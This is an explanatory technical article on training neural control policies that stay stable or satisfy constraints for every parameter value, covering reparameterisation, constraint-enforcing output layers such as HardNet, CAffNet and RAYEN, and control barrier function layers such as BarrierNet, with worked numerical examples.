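# Policy classes that are safe for every parameter value and can be trained by ordinary gradient descent

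## What it means for every parameter value to be safe

A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does next. A cruise controller turns a measured speed into a throttle setting, and a walking robot's policy turns joint angles into motor torques. A learned policy contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm changes to improve performance. Ordinary training optimizes only performance, so it can produce a policy that scores well but tips the robot over. One solution, which draws on control theory and machine learning, is to restrict training to a class of policies that are safe for every parameter value. Each policy in the class guarantees a stated property, such as that the system stays inside a safe region or settles to rest.

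### Policies, feedback and stability

Write θ for the adjustable numbers, the policy's parameters, and π_θ for the policy itself. In deep reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards, θ is usually the set of weights of a neural network, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. Training needs a loss L(θ), a number that grows as the policy does worse. Gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest and takes a small step the opposite way:

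θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size.

Nothing in the policy-gradient update refers to safety. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), policy-gradient methods work with any policy parameterisation that is differentiable in θ. A designer can therefore change the policy's form without changing the training algorithm.

The policy acts on a system with a state x, such as a list of positions and speeds. In discrete time, the action is u = π_θ(x) and the next state is x⁺ = f(x, u). Each action changes the state, and each new state changes the next action, so the policy and the system form a closed loop. Safety is a property of the whole loop, because a policy that looks harmless as a function can still amplify a small error on each pass through it.

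In control theory, an invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. A Lyapunov function is a non-negative function V of the state, something like an energy, whose decrease proves stability. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (Manchester, Revay and Wang, 2021) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose V(x) − V(x⁺) ≥ ε|x|² at every state x, where x⁺ is the next state and ε > 0. When this inequality is summed along a trajectory, the left side telescopes to at most V(x₀) because V is non-negative, so the sum of |x|² is at most V(x₀)/ε. Since this sum is finite, the state must go to zero.

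### One gradient step across the boundary

Without control, the state of the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u grows by a fifth at every step. The policy u = (a − 1.2)x, with one trainable number a, changes the system to x⁺ = a·x. After n steps the state is aⁿ times its starting value, so it shrinks toward zero when |a| < 1 and grows without bound when |a| > 1. The function V(x) = x² falls by (1 − a²)x² per step. This decrease is positive for every nonzero x exactly when |a| < 1, so V is a Lyapunov function for those values of a.

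Suppose training has reached a = 0.95, the loss has gradient −2 with respect to a, and the step size is 0.05. The next update sets a to 0.95 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05, which makes a stable loop unstable without any bug or unusual data. At 0.95 an initial error shrinks to about 0.6% of its size in 100 time steps, while at 1.05 it grows about 130-fold.

The loss may well favour such a step, because a = 1.05 uses gentler actions than a = 0.95 and a short training run can end before the growth adds much to the loss. In *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, some of the comparison policies, which had no stability guarantee, appeared stable over the 100-second training horizon but diverged when the run continued.

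### Four ways to seek safety

The most common remedy is a penalty, an extra term in the loss for unsafe behaviour. If we add 6·max(0, |a| − 1) to the example and keep the original gradient at −2, the penalty and its gradient are both zero at a = 0.95, so the next step still takes a to 1.05. There the penalty adds 6 to the gradient, making the total 4, and a falls to 0.85. The next two steps take it back to 0.95 and 1.05, and the cycle repeats, so every third policy is unstable for as long as training runs. A weight of 1 instead of 6 is worse, because the total gradient is still −1 when a is above 1, and a keeps growing.

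More careful schemes reduce the problem but don't remove it. They adjust the penalty weight during training or start penalising before the limit is reached. *CSPO* (2026) describes how augmented Lagrangian methods, which combine an adjustable weight with a quadratic penalty, can oscillate in deep reinforcement learning and often need tuning for each task. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised difficulty even with a single adjustable weight.

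A constrained optimiser makes safety a condition on each update. For the scalar a, this only requires moving a to the nearest point of the interval from −0.99 to 0.99 after every step. For a neural network, nobody can write down the set of safe weights, so the projection needs an estimate of that set. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) builds this estimate during training. It starts with a backup controller that has a known Lyapunov function on a region Ω, and adds a neural network whose output is initially zero, so the first policy equals the backup. Safety means that the action is admissible, the next state stays in Ω, and the Lyapunov function falls by at least a fixed fraction of the decrease that the backup guarantees.

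Each iteration proposes an ordinary gradient step and simulates the resulting policy to measure the safety conditions. The algorithm combines these measurements with those from recent updates and a bound on how sharply the conditions can curve as the weights change. It then solves a small convex problem to find the nearest update that the bound certifies as safe. If a fresh simulation contradicts the bound, the algorithm increases the bound's curvature constant and tries again. If the first policy is safe and each update preserves safety, every policy in the sequence is safe.

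In a regression test with an output limit of 1.4, checked at 64 grid points, the projected network fitted the target where the limit allowed and flattened out at the limit elsewhere. A network trained with a penalty of weight 1 exceeded the limit, even though Cao and colleagues gave it gradients of the constraint, which their own method doesn't use. In a second test, a policy trained to imitate a deliberately harmful expert still kept the backup's stabilising region, while the expert failed over a substantial part of the state space.

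The guarantee rests on two approximations. Cao and colleagues say the curvature constants are difficult to compute exactly for neural policies, so they estimate them from observed slopes. They also check safety on a finite set of scenarios instead of the whole region. Even without these approximations, the guarantee would cover only the parameter vectors visited during training, so it would be lost if someone later fine-tuned the network with a plain optimiser.

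Verification after training keeps the optimiser unchanged and tries to prove the finished policy safe. This is needed because, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) notes, training uses finitely many samples, while a Lyapunov condition must hold at every state in a continuous domain. The paper uses a solver based on interval arithmetic, which splits the domain into pieces and checks each one. Close to the equilibrium, the solver's conservative intervals always contain zero, so that neighbourhood needs a separate argument. If a check fails, the procedure returns to training. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) also feeds counterexamples back into training until it can certify an estimate of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop converges to its equilibrium.

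Proofs of this kind take a lot of computation. *Hyperlyve* (2026) shows that the problem is co-NP-complete for Lyapunov functions built from piecewise-linear networks, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Its tool enumerates the linear pieces of such networks more than 150 times faster than competing tools, so more problems are becoming practical to verify. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) still describes exact verification as difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a two-dimensional quadrotor benchmark that uses a small network in place of the true dynamics. A successful proof also covers only one θ, so the next gradient step would require a new proof.

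### A class with no unstable member

The remaining approach redefines the trainable number θ so that a = tanh θ, where tanh is the S-shaped function that maps every real number into the open interval from −1 to 1. The policy becomes u = (tanh θ − 1.2)x, and θ may be any real number.

We can now repeat the step that failed, using the same loss, optimiser and step size. At a = 0.95, θ ≈ 1.832. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to θ is −2 × (1 − a²) = −2 × 0.0975 = −0.195. The update adds 0.00975 to θ, which raises a to about 0.951, so the loop stays stable.

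The factor 1 − a² is both the slope of tanh and the rate at which the Lyapunov function V = x² decreases. The gradient that pushes the loop towards instability therefore weakens as the loop gets closer to it, which keeps the loop stable but slows training. At a = 0.99, the gradient with respect to θ is only 2% of the gradient with respect to a. If the loss kept its slope of −2, plain descent on a would take a from 0.95 to beyond 0.99 in one step, while descent on θ would need about 200. If the loss has its minimum at a = 1 or above, descent sends θ towards infinity, and a approaches 1 without reaching it.

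Reparameterising also changes the path of training. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026), in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, analyse this effect for small neural controllers of a scalar linear system. They prove that ordinary policy gradient keeps those controllers stabilising with high probability if the step sizes and initial weights meet explicit conditions. The tanh class needs no such conditions, so even a far too large step gives a policy that is stable, though poor.

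A stable system can still correct errors very slowly, however. At a = 0.999, an error takes almost 700 steps to halve. In single precision, tanh θ rounds to exactly 1 once θ passes about 9, and the error then stops shrinking. A designer who wants a margin can use a = 0.98·tanh θ, which caps |a| at 0.98 but excludes the stable values with |a| between 0.98 and 1.

### Direct parameterisations and completeness

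A policy class is safe by construction if every parameter vector θ gives a policy with the stated property, under stated assumptions about the system. Such a class usually comes from a direct parameterisation, which is a smooth map from unconstrained vectors θ onto a class of models that all have the property. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, distinguish this from a convex parameterisation, in which training must keep θ inside a convex set. They report that enforcing this constraint with projections or barrier terms (penalties that become infinite at the edge of the set) is already a major computational bottleneck at about 1,000 neurons for the networks they study.

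A parameterisation can be safe for every θ without covering every safe policy. For example, a = 0.5·tanh θ is safe for every θ but cannot express a = 0.9, which is also safe. Training a directly can reach every stable value, but it can also reach every unstable one. A parameterisation is complete if it reaches every member of the class it is meant to cover. For the class |a| < 1, a = tanh θ is complete.

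Completeness is always relative to a particular class, so a map can be complete and still miss some safe policies. Wang and Manchester prove that their map produces exactly the networks that pass a certain matrix test for bounded sensitivity. Passing the test guarantees the bound, but a network can respect the bound and still fail the test, in which case no θ produces it.

The tanh trick also works in more than one dimension. A linear loop x⁺ = Ax is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of the matrix A has magnitude below 1, but the set of such matrices is not convex. Manchester and colleagues show this with two matrices, one with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) and the other with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both have largest eigenvalue 0.5, so both are stable, but their average has an eigenvalue of 1.25 and is unstable.

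A direct parameterisation avoids this shape. For n states, let W be any 2n × 2n matrix and let H = WWᵀ + εI, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number that makes H positive definite. Let H₁₁, H₁₂, H₂₁ and H₂₂ be the four n × n blocks of H. Then let F = −H₁₂, E = ½(H₁₁ + H₂₂ + S) and A = E⁻¹F, where S is any matrix with Sᵀ = −S. Every choice of W and S gives a stable A, and every stable A arises from some choice. The one-state case shows why A is stable. The formula becomes a = −2H₁₂/(H₁₁ + H₂₂), and positive definiteness means H₁₂² < H₁₁H₂₂. So |H₁₂| is less than the geometric mean of H₁₁ and H₂₂, which never exceeds their arithmetic mean, and therefore |a| < 1.

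Manchester and colleagues use this map to learn models of dynamics. Applying it to policies is harder because the designer chooses only the policy, while the closed loop depends on both the policy and the system. When the system has fewer actuators than states, there are many stable matrices A that no policy can produce.

Barbara and colleagues set three requirements for a policy class. It should be stable by design, meaning that every policy in it gives a robustly stable closed loop. It should be expressive, covering as many high-performing policies as stability permits. It should also be differentiable, meaning that its policies depend smoothly on an unconstrained parameter vector θ. They treat stability and differentiability as hard requirements and expressiveness as a soft one. This ranking is sensible, but expressiveness still matters, because a class containing only one weak stabilising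 policy would meet both hard requirements and be useless. The hard requirements make the stability guarantee independent of the reward, the data and the optimiser.

### Which properties, and under which assumptions

Designers build in four main kinds of property, none of which guarantees safety in general. An output constraint limits the action, for instance to |u| ≤ 1. In the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u, a policy can satisfy this constraint at every step while the state grows without bound, because once x exceeds 5, even u = −1 can't stop the growth. An invariant set prevents this by confining the state, in this system for example to the interval from −5 to 5.

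A Lipschitz bound γ means that the output changes by at most γ times the change in the input. This bound cannot establish stability without a bound on the rest of the loop. For example, the policy u = −0.1x has γ = 0.1, but it leaves the example with a = 1.1 unstable. Even a stable loop can leave the unit disc and return, because stability only constrains where the state ends up. The first of the two matrices above sends the state (0, 1) to (2, 0) before it decays.

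Several mechanisms produce these properties. A projection layer replaces a network's raw output with the nearest permitted output. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) uses such layers to make a policy decrease a known Lyapunov function. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021) builds in contraction, a strong form of stability in which trajectories with the same inputs converge to each other exponentially, wherever they start.

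Each guarantee holds only under assumptions, most of which already appear in the scalar policy. That policy subtracts 1.2x because the designer believes the growth factor is 1.2. If the true factor is 1.3, setting a = 0.95 gives the real loop a multiplier of 1.05. If the factor is right but the sensor reads 30% low, the same setting gives a multiplier of 1.025. In both cases |tanh θ| is still below 1, but the physical system diverges. For their most general setting, Barbara and colleagues assume an observer (a running estimate of the state) that reproduces the system's dynamics exactly when there are no disturbances. They name the need for a good observer, and implicitly a good model, as the drawback of their method.

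Cao and colleagues raise the related objection that projecting a policy's actions requires the designer to know the constraint set explicitly and leaves the network's own parameters uncertified. The lack of certification matters only if someone uses the network without the projection, since the policy consists of both. But the need to specify the safe set is a real limitation, because if the designer specifies it wrongly, the guarantee applies to the wrong set. There may also be no policy that can stay within the specified set. With |u| ≤ 1, no policy can keep the example inside the interval from −8 to 8, because from x = 8 the best available action leads to 8.6.

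## Layers that force outputs to satisfy linear and convex constraints

To keep the earlier system x⁺ = 1.2x + u between −5 and 5 with |u| ≤ 1, each action must also satisfy −5 − 1.2x ≤ u ≤ 5 − 1.2x. At x = 4.5, for example, u must lie between −1 and −0.4. A fixed final layer can enforce this limit for every θ by lowering any output above −0.4 to −0.4, and gradient descent can train the network through the layer. Limits are harder to enforce on actions with several components, because one limit can involve all of them and correcting one violation can cause another.

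### One linear constraint

Suppose the network produces a raw output y, a vector, and the final output z must satisfy aᵀz ≤ b for a given vector a and number b. The permitted outputs form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If y already satisfies the constraint, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest permitted point lies on the boundary, and the shortest way there runs at right angles to it, which is the direction of a. The corrected output is therefore y − ta for some t > 0, and solving aᵀ(y − ta) = b gives t = (aᵀy − b)/|a|². The function ReLU(s) = max(0, s), a standard component of neural networks, combines the two cases:

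P(y) = y − a·ReLU(aᵀy − b)/|a|².

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) works through the case a = [−1; 1] and b = 0, which requires the first component to be at least as large as the second. For the raw output [3; 5], aᵀy = 2 and |a|² = 2, so t = 1 and the corrected output is [3; 5] − [−1; 1] = [4; 4].

Both a and b can depend on the network's input, so a policy's limits can change with the state. Control researchers used this formula before HardNet, but it handles only one inequality.

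### Several constraints at once

With several constraints, finding the nearest permitted point generally means solving an optimisation problem for every input. HardNet-Aff, the main construction in HardNet, keeps a closed formula by giving up the nearest point. It takes constraints of the form b_l(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ b_u(x), where each row of the matrix A(x) defines a weighted sum of the outputs, and b_l and b_u hold the lower and upper bounds on these sums. A bound may be infinite, and equal bounds give an equality constraint. Leaving out the dependence on x, the layer is

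P(y) = y + A⁺[ReLU(b_l − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − b_u)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Multiplying P(y) by A shows why this works. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, AP(y) = Ay + ReLU(b_l − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − b_u). Each row of Ay is therefore corrected independently of the others. Values below their lower bound rise to it, values above their upper bound fall to it, and the rest don't change.

The formula assumes that at least one output satisfies all the constraints and that the matrix A(x) has full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Without full row rank, AAᵀ has no inverse. If the output has n components, A(x) can therefore have at most n rows. Each row has two bounds, so the layer can enforce up to 2n inequalities.

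The opening example breaks the rank condition because it puts two rows of limits, −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 and −5 − 1.2x ≤ u ≤ 5 − 1.2x, on a single output. The designer can merge them into one row by keeping the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. With several outputs, the rows usually point in different directions and cannot be merged this way.

Because HardNet-Aff does not return the nearest permitted point, it can also move an output farther than necessary. Take the constraints y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 and the raw output [2; −3], which violates only y₁ ≤ 1. The nearest permitted point is [1; −3], but HardNet-Aff also holds y₁ + y₂ at its old value of −1 and returns [1; −2]. The extra movement grows as the constraint rows become closer to parallel. With rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), correcting a violation of 1 in the first row while holding the second row's value moves y₂ by 100. The result satisfies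 the constraints, but in a policy it could be a violent action.

### The universal approximation theorem

Ordinary neural networks are universal approximators, meaning a large enough network can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. Min and Azizan prove that adding the HardNet-Aff layer preserves this property, provided the inputs come from such a region, A(x) varies continuously over it, and the two assumptions above hold. Specifically, if the raw networks can approximate every function in some class, the corrected networks can approximate every function in that class that satisfies the constraints. For one common measure of average error, ReLU networks achieve this if they can be as deep as necessary and their width is at least the number of outputs and at least one more than the number of inputs.

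The proof relies on the layer being continuous and leaving permitted outputs unchanged. Let f be a target function that satisfies the constraints and f_θ a raw network close to it. The target violates nothing, so the raw network can violate a row by no more than the difference between its row value and the target's. Write ‖A‖ for the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. The violations, taken together as a vector, then have length at most ‖A‖·|f − f_θ|, and A⁺ stretches them by at most ‖A⁺‖. Counting the upper and lower violations separately gives

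|f − P(f_θ)| ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖)·|f − f_θ|.

The factor in brackets has a finite maximum K over the inputs because A is continuous and keeps full row rank. The corrected network is therefore within ε of the target whenever the raw network is within ε/K of it, and such a raw network exists by the ordinary approximation theorem.

K is 3 for a single constraint but about 400 for the nearly parallel rows above, so the theorem may require the raw network to be far more accurate than the final error suggests. Projection to the nearest point of a convex set (a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points) has a factor of 1, because it never moves an output further from any permitted point. Min and Azizan use this fact to prove the same theorem for HardNet-Cvx, a version for general convex sets that uses an optimisation solver instead of a formula.

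The theorem establishes only that good weights exist, not how large the network must be or whether gradient descent will find those weights. Gradient descent may fail to find them because the layer can block the gradient in some directions. The theorem also covers only target functions that satisfy the stated constraints, so if those constraints rule out a good and safe action, even a larger network can't output it.

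### HardNet's experiments

In one test, Min and Azizan trained networks to fit a function on the interval from −2 to 2, using 50 samples from only −1.2 to 1.2. Each of four pieces of the interval had its own upper or lower limit. HardNet-Aff had a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a plain network, 2.36 for one trained with a penalty, and 1.15 for DC3, an earlier method that reduces violations by taking gradient steps on the output. HardNet-Aff violated no limit at the 401 test points, while the other three methods' largest violations averaged between 2.3 and 3.7.

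Most of the gain in accuracy came from the information in the limits. When Min and Azizan drew samples from the whole interval, the error was 0.06 for HardNet-Aff and 0.04 to 0.05 for the other methods. The layer helped where the network had no data, and elsewhere it either had no effect or made the fit slightly worse.

Another test trained networks to solve non-convex optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints. That is the most constraints the rank condition allows if each takes one row. HardNet-Aff satisfied them all and reached an average objective of −14.10, where lower is better. A conventional solver reached −14.28 but took 1,182 milliseconds, compared with 6.7 for HardNet-Aff. DC3 also satisfied the constraints but reached only −12.57. HardNet-Aff first had to be trained, which took about 1,344 seconds, compared with 78 for the plain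 network.

The safe-control task was to steer a unicycle, a simple vehicle model with a position and a heading, past two elliptical obstacles while keeping a cost function low. For each obstacle, a control barrier function turned the safety requirement into a state-dependent linear constraint on the action. The learned policies added a network's output to the output of a nominal controller that ignored the obstacles, and HardNet-Aff then corrected the sum. Min and Azizan also tested the nominal controller with a quadratic program (QP) that replaced its action at each state with the nearest permitted one.

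| Policy | Cost | Largest violation | Evaluation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal controller with QP | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
| Plain network | 422 | 158 | 0.2 ms |
| Network trained with a penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 | 15.7 ms |
| HardNet-Aff | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |

HardNet-Aff's cost was about 8% higher than the penalty policy's and 45% lower than the QP's. The improvement over the QP probably comes more from training than from the correction formula, because the QP only stayed close to a controller that had not been trained to plan around the obstacles. The violations in the table overstate the danger, because a policy can violate the barrier conditions without hitting an obstacle. In the trajectories that Min and Azizan plot, the penalty and DC3 policies appear to miss the obstacles.

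### More constraints than outputs

A unicycle has two controls, so two obstacles use every row that HardNet-Aff allows. A third obstacle or a speed limit would generally break the rank condition. A more general pseudoinverse exists for dependent rows, but it doesn't guarantee a permitted output. For example, if one output has the limits u ≤ 1 and u ≤ 2 in separate rows, a raw output of 1.5 violates only u ≤ 1, by 0.5. The pseudoinverse averages the corrections of the two rows, so it subtracts only 0.25 and returns 1.25, which still violates u ≤ 1.

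*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the rank condition by searching over subsets of the constraints. If the raw output violates any constraint, the layer computes a candidate for every subset with no more constraints than there are outputs. Each candidate is meant to satisfy the constraints in its subset with equality. The layer discards candidates that violate any constraint and returns the remaining one closest to the raw output. When a subset's equalities allow more than one point, a second network output selects the candidate's position along the corresponding face.

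At least one candidate survives if any permitted output exists. A region defined by linear inequalities has a corner or, if it has no corners, a flat face that contains no smaller face. With n outputs, at most n constraints held at equality define that corner or face, so the search includes a subset whose candidate lies on it. Zhao and colleagues also prove a universal approximation theorem for this layer.

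HardNet and CAffNet were both tested on problems with more constraints than outputs, which are outside HardNet's assumptions. One, a curve-fitting problem, had two upper and two lower limits on a single output. HardNet violated the limits slightly, but merging them into one interval would have restored its guarantee. The unicycle test is more informative because it combined three obstacles with limits on position, heading and speeds, for a total of 13 constraints on two controls. HardNet violated 2.6% of the constraints and hit obstacles in the plotted run, while CAffNet violated none. CAffNet's cost was nearly twice HardNet's (about 862,000 against 451,000).

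Zhao and colleagues also trained a network without the layer and added the correction afterwards. The robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal, which suggests that the network needs to be trained with the correction.

The search takes longer as problems grow. It checks 91 subsets for the unicycle (13 single constraints and 78 pairs), but 1,023 for an optimisation problem with five outputs and 11 inequalities. On that problem, CAffNet took about 1.3 seconds to process the 1,000 test cases and HardNet took less than 2 milliseconds, although HardNet violated nearly all of the equality constraints. A reduced version of the search that checks only single constraints and the largest subsets, 473 in total, cut the time by about 45% and reached the same objective. The action can also jump, because the closest candidate can switch abruptly as the state changes.

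### Rescaling towards an interior point

RAYEN, which Tordesillas, How and Hutter introduced in 2023, avoids both the rank condition and the search. The designer supplies an anchor u₀, a point strictly inside the permitted set. If the raw output y lies outside the set, the layer returns the point where the line segment from u₀ to y crosses the boundary. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) gives the formula for linear constraints aᵢᵀy ≤ bᵢ. The layer multiplies y − u₀ by the smallest of 1 and the ratios (bᵢ − aᵢᵀu₀)/(aᵢᵀ(y − u₀)), counting only ratios with a positive denominator, and adds the result to u₀. With the earlier constraint and u₀ = [2; 0], the raw output [3; 5] has a ratio of 2/4, so the layer returns [2.5; 2.5] instead of the nearest permitted point, [4; 4]. Related formulas cover balls and some other convex sets.

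The need for an anchor limits this method's use in control. A fixed anchor can't work in the opening example, because x = 5 requires u = −1 and x = −5 requires u = 1, so no single action is safe in every state. Min and Azizan list RAYEN among the methods for constraints that don't depend on the input. An anchor that changes with the state is easy to find for one output, where the midpoint of the allowed interval works, but with many constraints, finding one can require solving an optimisation problem at each state.

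Schneider and Kuhn's own layer shortens the line a second time. It multiplies the result by a factor r that depends on the squared distance ρ = |y − u₀|² and rises towards 1 as the distance grows. One choice is r(ρ) = 0.1 + 0.9ρ/(ρ + 1). For the raw output [3; 5], ρ = 26 and r ≈ 0.967, so the layer returns roughly [2.48; 2.42], which is just inside the boundary. For a fixed permitted set, every interior point is now the corrected version of exactly one raw output, so the map parameterises the whole interior, much as a = tanh θ does for the interval from −1 to 1.

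This layer also moves outputs that were already permitted (with the same anchor, it changes [3; 0] to [2.55; 0]), so HardNet's proof of universal approximation doesn't apply. Schneider and Kuhn instead approximate the target by a function that stays strictly inside the set, apply the layer's inverse to that function, and use the network to approximate the result.

The layer keeps distinct raw outputs distinct, so it doesn't lose gradient directions as projection to the boundary does. However, it can approach the boundary but never reach it, and the best action is often on the boundary, as with full braking. Let d be the distance from the anchor to the best boundary point, and let L be the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the output. If the raw outputs stay within distance M of the anchor and M ≥ d, the extra loss is at most L·(1 − r(M²))·d. With the r above and M = 10, this is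 at most 0.9% of L·d.

Schneider and Kuhn compared several layers on a portfolio problem with 11 assets and a cap of 25% on each. Their layer achieved a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for RAYEN and 0.44 for projection to the nearest point. HardNet scored 0.46, but in an adapted form, because its original formula doesn't apply to a problem with 12 rows of constraints and 11 outputs. On a ride-sharing problem, their layer, RAYEN, HardNet and DC3 all served 84% of demand, while projection to the nearest point served 72%. The advantage of the smoother map depends on the task, and neither task tests a policy that stabilises a physical system.

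### General convex sets and solver tolerance

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) again uses the permitted point nearest to the raw output, and calculates it with an iterative algorithm called Douglas–Rachford splitting. For constraints Ey = q and l ≤ Cy ≤ u, it introduces extra variables v = Cy. The permitted pairs (y, v) are then those that lie in two simpler sets, one defined by the equalities Ey = q and v = Cy, and the other by the bounds l ≤ v ≤ u. Projecting onto the first set takes a linear calculation, and projecting onto the second only requires clipping v. The algorithm alternates between the two projections while pulling y towards the raw output. It converges to the nearest permitted point under a mild condition (strict feasibility). The method needs no rank condition and also handles curved sets such as second-order cones.

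Training doesn't need to store every iteration. After convergence, another iteration leaves the algorithm's internal state s unchanged, so s = Φ(s, y), where Φ is one iteration. Differentiating this equation gives a linear system for the gradient, which Πnet solves approximately. Grontas and colleagues report that Πnet improves training time and solution quality by orders of magnitude over earlier learned methods. They also use it to plan the motion of several vehicles.

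In practice the algorithm stops after a fixed number of iterations. Its output satisfies the equality constraints, apart from rounding, but satisfies the inequalities only approximately. For example, if the constraint is y ≤ 1 and the algorithm starts at zero, with its scaling parameter at 1/2 and its relaxation parameter at 1, a raw output of 9 becomes 1.075 after 10 iterations and 1.0002 after 20. A raw output of 900 becomes 8.9 after 10 iterations and 1.016 after 20. Some values of θ produce very large raw outputs, so no single bound on the violation holds for every θ after a fixed number of iterations. A designer can bound the raw outputs first, or keep iterating until the measured violation is small enough.

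Other extensions also rely on iterative solvers. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles nonlinear constraints by repeatedly approximating them as linear and adjusting the output. Under certain regularity conditions, it can satisfy the constraints to any chosen tolerance. *ShardNet* (2026) extends HardNet-Cvx to unions of regions with flat faces, which can describe non-convex sets such as the free space around an obstacle.

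The closed formulas of HardNet-Aff, CAffNet and the radial layers satisfy linear constraints exactly, apart from rounding error. Whether a small error matters depends on what the constraint is for. Exceeding an actuator limit by 0.001 usually has no effect, because the actuator can't deliver the excess. But in the opening example, x = 5 permits only u = −1. An output of −0.999 takes the state to 5.001, and no permitted action can then bring it back. A tighter limit, such as requiring the next state to stay between −4.9 and 4.9, leaves room to correct the error. If an error of 0.001 then takes the state to 4.901, an action of −0.9812 brings it back to 4.9.

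## Control-barrier-function layers

In the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u, each action changes the state within one step, so a limit on the next state is also a limit on the action. A car approaching a wall is harder to handle because braking changes its speed first and its position only later, so a crash can become unavoidable before the car reaches the wall. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function of the state that turns a requirement on all future states into a linear condition on the present action.

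### The barrier condition

Work on CBFs mostly uses continuous time, where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. It usually assumes control-affine dynamics, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which f(x) is the drift without any action and the action enters linearly. Let h be a smooth function that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate ḣ = ∇h(x)ᵀf(x) + ∇h(x)ᵀg(x)u. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

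∇h(x)ᵀf(x) + ∇h(x)ᵀg(x)u ≥ −p·h(x), where p > 0.

The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the safe set, where h is large, but not at all at the boundary, where h = 0. It also implies that h·e^(pt) never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−pt), and a state that starts in the safe set stays there. The general theory replaces p·h with any strictly increasing function α(h) with α(0) = 0.

Because the policy receives x as input, the condition is a single linear inequality in u, which the layers of the previous section can enforce. Suppose a robot is at distance d from a wall and its action is its speed v towards the wall. With h = d, ḣ = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ pd. If p = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 2 metres away, and this limit falls as it gets closer.

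### The braking example

A car's action is its acceleration u, so ḋ = −v and v̇ = u. The safety requirement is still d ≥ 0, but ḋ doesn't contain u, so the barrier condition says nothing about the action. A higher-order CBF solves this by applying the condition twice. Define

ψ₁ = ḋ + p₁d = −v + p₁d.

If ψ₁ stays non-negative, the earlier argument keeps d non-negative. To keep ψ₁ non-negative, we treat it as a barrier function too and require ψ̇₁ + p₂ψ₁ ≥ 0. For constant p₁, ψ̇₁ = −u − p₁v, so the requirement is

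u ≤ −(p₁ + p₂)v + p₁p₂d.

At d = 10 and v = 4, the coefficients p₁ = p₂ = 1 give u ≤ −8 + 10 = 2, so the car may still speed up. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, the limit is −4 + 2.5 = −1.5, so the car must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. Both choices prevent a crash if the brakes are strong enough, but the smaller coefficients make the car slow down much earlier.

In general, the designer differentiates until the action appears. The number of derivatives is called the relative degree, and each one adds another coefficient.

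### BarrierNet

Hand-picked coefficients tend to be too cautious in some situations. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) lets a neural network choose them. For each observation, such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, the network outputs the positive coefficients and the cost of a QP, which then finds the action u that minimises

½uᵀHu + Fᵀu

subject to the barrier conditions and the actuator limits. H is a positive definite matrix and F a vector. With H = 1 and F = −r, for example, the QP returns the permitted action closest to the network's proposal r.

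Training needs to know how this action changes when r or p changes. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the solution of a QP satisfies, provide the answer. For one action and one limit u ≤ c, they include the equations

u − r + λ = 0 and λ(u − c) = 0,

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 measures how hard the limit pushes against the proposal. The implicit function theorem allows us to differentiate these equations instead of the solver's steps. Writing du for a small change in u, we get du + dλ = dr and (u − c)dλ + λ(du − dc) = 0. If the limit is inactive, then λ = 0 and u < c, so dλ = 0 and du = dr. If it is active with λ > 0, then u = c and du = dc. With many actions and constraints, the same step produces a larger linear system. When r equals c exactly, λ and u − c are both zero and the equations don't determine a unique derivative, so the software has to pick one.

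An active limit blocks the gradient to the proposal r, but BarrierNet can still learn through the coefficients in c. Suppose p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, d = 10 and v = 4, and the network proposes r = 0. The QP then returns u = −1.5. If the target action is −1 and the loss is ½(u + 1)², the gradient with respect to u is −0.5. Since ∂c/∂p₁ = −v + p₂d = 1, the gradient with respect to p₁ is also −0.5, and p₂ has the same gradient by symmetry. A gradient step with learning rate 0.2 raises both coefficients to 0.6. The limit becomes −4.8 + 3.6 = −1.2, which moves the action towards the target.

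### Why the coefficients can be trained

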